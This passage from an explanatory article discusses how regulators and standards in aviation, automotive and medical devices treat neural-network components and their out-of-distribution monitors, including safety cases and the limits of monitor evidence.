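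Under that limit, a level C network would need a conventional monitor at level A to guard against catastrophic failures. For hazardous failures, which are one grade less severe, ARP4754 can allow two independent parts at level C. Both parts could then be learned, but the manufacturer would have to show that they were independent, which is difficult if they share training data.

The standard is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments until mid-September. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

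The joint study by EASA and Daedalean shows how such assurance might work for a camera system that looks for other aircraft. Cima and colleagues consider how to divide assurance levels between the network and the other components, based on the hazards the network contributes to.

Their development process follows a W shape instead of the conventional V, which runs from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The W adds steps for collecting data, training the model and testing it on separate images. Engineers then convert the model for the on-board computer, test it again and confirm independently that they used the data correctly.

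Converting the network for the on-board computer can also affect the monitor. Suppose a box-abstraction monitor accepts feature values from 1 to 3, and the computer stores values between 0 and 8 in 8 bits. Rounding turns a feature value of 3.00 into 3.01, which causes a false alarm although the image hasn't changed. Engineers therefore have to test the monitor with the converted network as well as the original. The study is not binding and creates no expectation of approval, but EASA used some of the findings in its first guidance on machine learning.

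### Cars and medical devices

The rules for cars and medical devices differ in how much legal force they have:

| Document | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | guidance | published March 2024 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | proposal | published November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | voluntary standard | draft |
| ISO 21448 | voluntary standard | published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary specification | published December 2024 |
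| UN Regulation 157 | binding for approval where countries apply it | in force since 2021 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | non-binding recommendations | draft published January 2025 |

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a car works as designed, such as a camera's neural network missing a pedestrian in glare. It classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and requires developers to reduce the hazardous ones, including after release. A monitor can help by recording unfamiliar situations for engineers to examine, even if it doesn't affect the driving. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach to AI components and requires a structured argument that they are safe.

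UN Regulation 157 legally requires some monitoring in cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Such a car must be able to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or handing back control. The manufacturer describes its strategies and the approval authority assesses them, but the regulation sets no minimum detection rate. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has also drafted broader rules for automated driving, built around a safety case. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without advance approval, and the regulator investigates afterwards, as in the Tesla visibility case.

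US law requires manufacturers to obtain clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for many medical devices, but the agency's AI guidance only recommends how to support an application. The 2025 draft recommends plans for monitoring performance after release, mainly to detect gradual changes across hospitals and patients. Under separate guidance finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can obtain advance approval for specified changes to a model. A plan to retrain the network would also have to cover its monitor.

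In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a device that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and, when the images are too poor to use, reports that instead of a diagnosis. In the main trial, it could analyse about 96% of participants' images and detected 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease. The trial tested the quality check and the diagnosis together on real patients, so the results included any cases in which both failed. When the device gives no diagnosis, the patient can safely be sent to an eye doctor, whereas an aircraft on final approach has less time and fewer options.

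### Building the argument

Regulators in several fields ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues start with the hazards of the whole machine, derive requirements for each learned component, and then look for places where OOD detection can support the safety case.

During development, a detector can reveal gaps in the training data or regions where the model performs below a required level. Engineers can then collect more data or narrow the operating conditions. In operation, the detector checks whether the machine is being used in conditions like those of its tests, as the rest of the safety case assumes. Engineers must also watch for slow changes, update the case and, where necessary, retrain the model and the detector.

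For the runway network, the argument might run as follows:

- Tests show an acceptable error rate for clear approaches.
- The monitor detects departures from those conditions at a stated rate.
- The aircraft can break off the approach after an alarm.
- The remaining risk, including failures that the monitor misses, is acceptable.

Each step needs its own evidence. Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of requiring "a robust OOD detector". The manufacturer must also justify the images used to measure those rates and show that an alarm leaves enough time to climb away.

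Hodge and colleagues criticize studies that treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the other 1%. The committee's presentation on ARP6983 seems to take the opposite view when it describes safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at set thresholds. But the draft standard still requires engineers to assess the hazards of the whole system, so the two positions are closer than they sound. The thresholds have to come from that assessment, because a 95% detection rate is little evidence of safety until engineers work out what happens in the other 5% of cases.

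Turning alarms into probabilities is also difficult. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that run-time monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, although a safety argument may need a probability of failure. If a network is wrong on one image in 1,000, and its monitor catches 95% of the errors with 1% false alarms, the probability of an error after no alarm is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.05}{0.001 \times 0.05 + 0.999 \times 0.99} \approx 0.00005,$$

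or one in 20,000. Here the absence of an alarm is strong evidence. With the box-abstraction monitor on ordinary runway images, it lowered the probability of an error only from 20.2% to 18.1%. The figures may also differ between rain and dry weather, and the machine may not know for certain which it is in.

Hodge and colleagues found little work on verifying out-of-distribution detectors in safety-critical fields, and few common baselines outside image analysis. Most studies examine how unfamiliar data affect the learned component, not how its errors spread through the rest of the machine.

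### What engineers can verify today

Engineers can support different claims with different kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | What they can verify before release | What they have to estimate from data |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on position, speed or time | every limit and the response to it | how often the network is wrong within the limits |
| Statistical score with a short formula | the calculation and its timing | false alarms and missed errors |
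| Learned detector | that the computer runs the trained model correctly and on time | false alarms, missed errors and which properties of the input it uses |

Rules have the strongest claim to count as safety evidence because conventional software standards already cover them. They support the claim that the network is operating under conditions engineers tested, but not that its answer is right. Even within its permitted limits, the drone's network missed about one mannequin in eight.

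A statistical score computed from brightness or edges can be independent of the network's features, and engineers can inspect the whole calculation. They can also measure its false alarms on ordinary flights, but its detection rate is much harder to defend.

Learned detectors raise the same questions about data and training as the network they monitor. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and dropout insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, but suitable for verification and for systems with low safety requirements. Their judgement applies to current approximations. A learned detector tested on enough real failures of its network could still receive safety credit for the failures it catches.

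Until then, a manufacturer can install a learned detector without relying on it in the safety case, much as Cofer's taxiing system used conventional monitors for its safety limits. The detector's misses then don't weaken the safety case, but the manufacturer still has to analyse its false alarms, because each one could trigger a fallback that carries its own risk.
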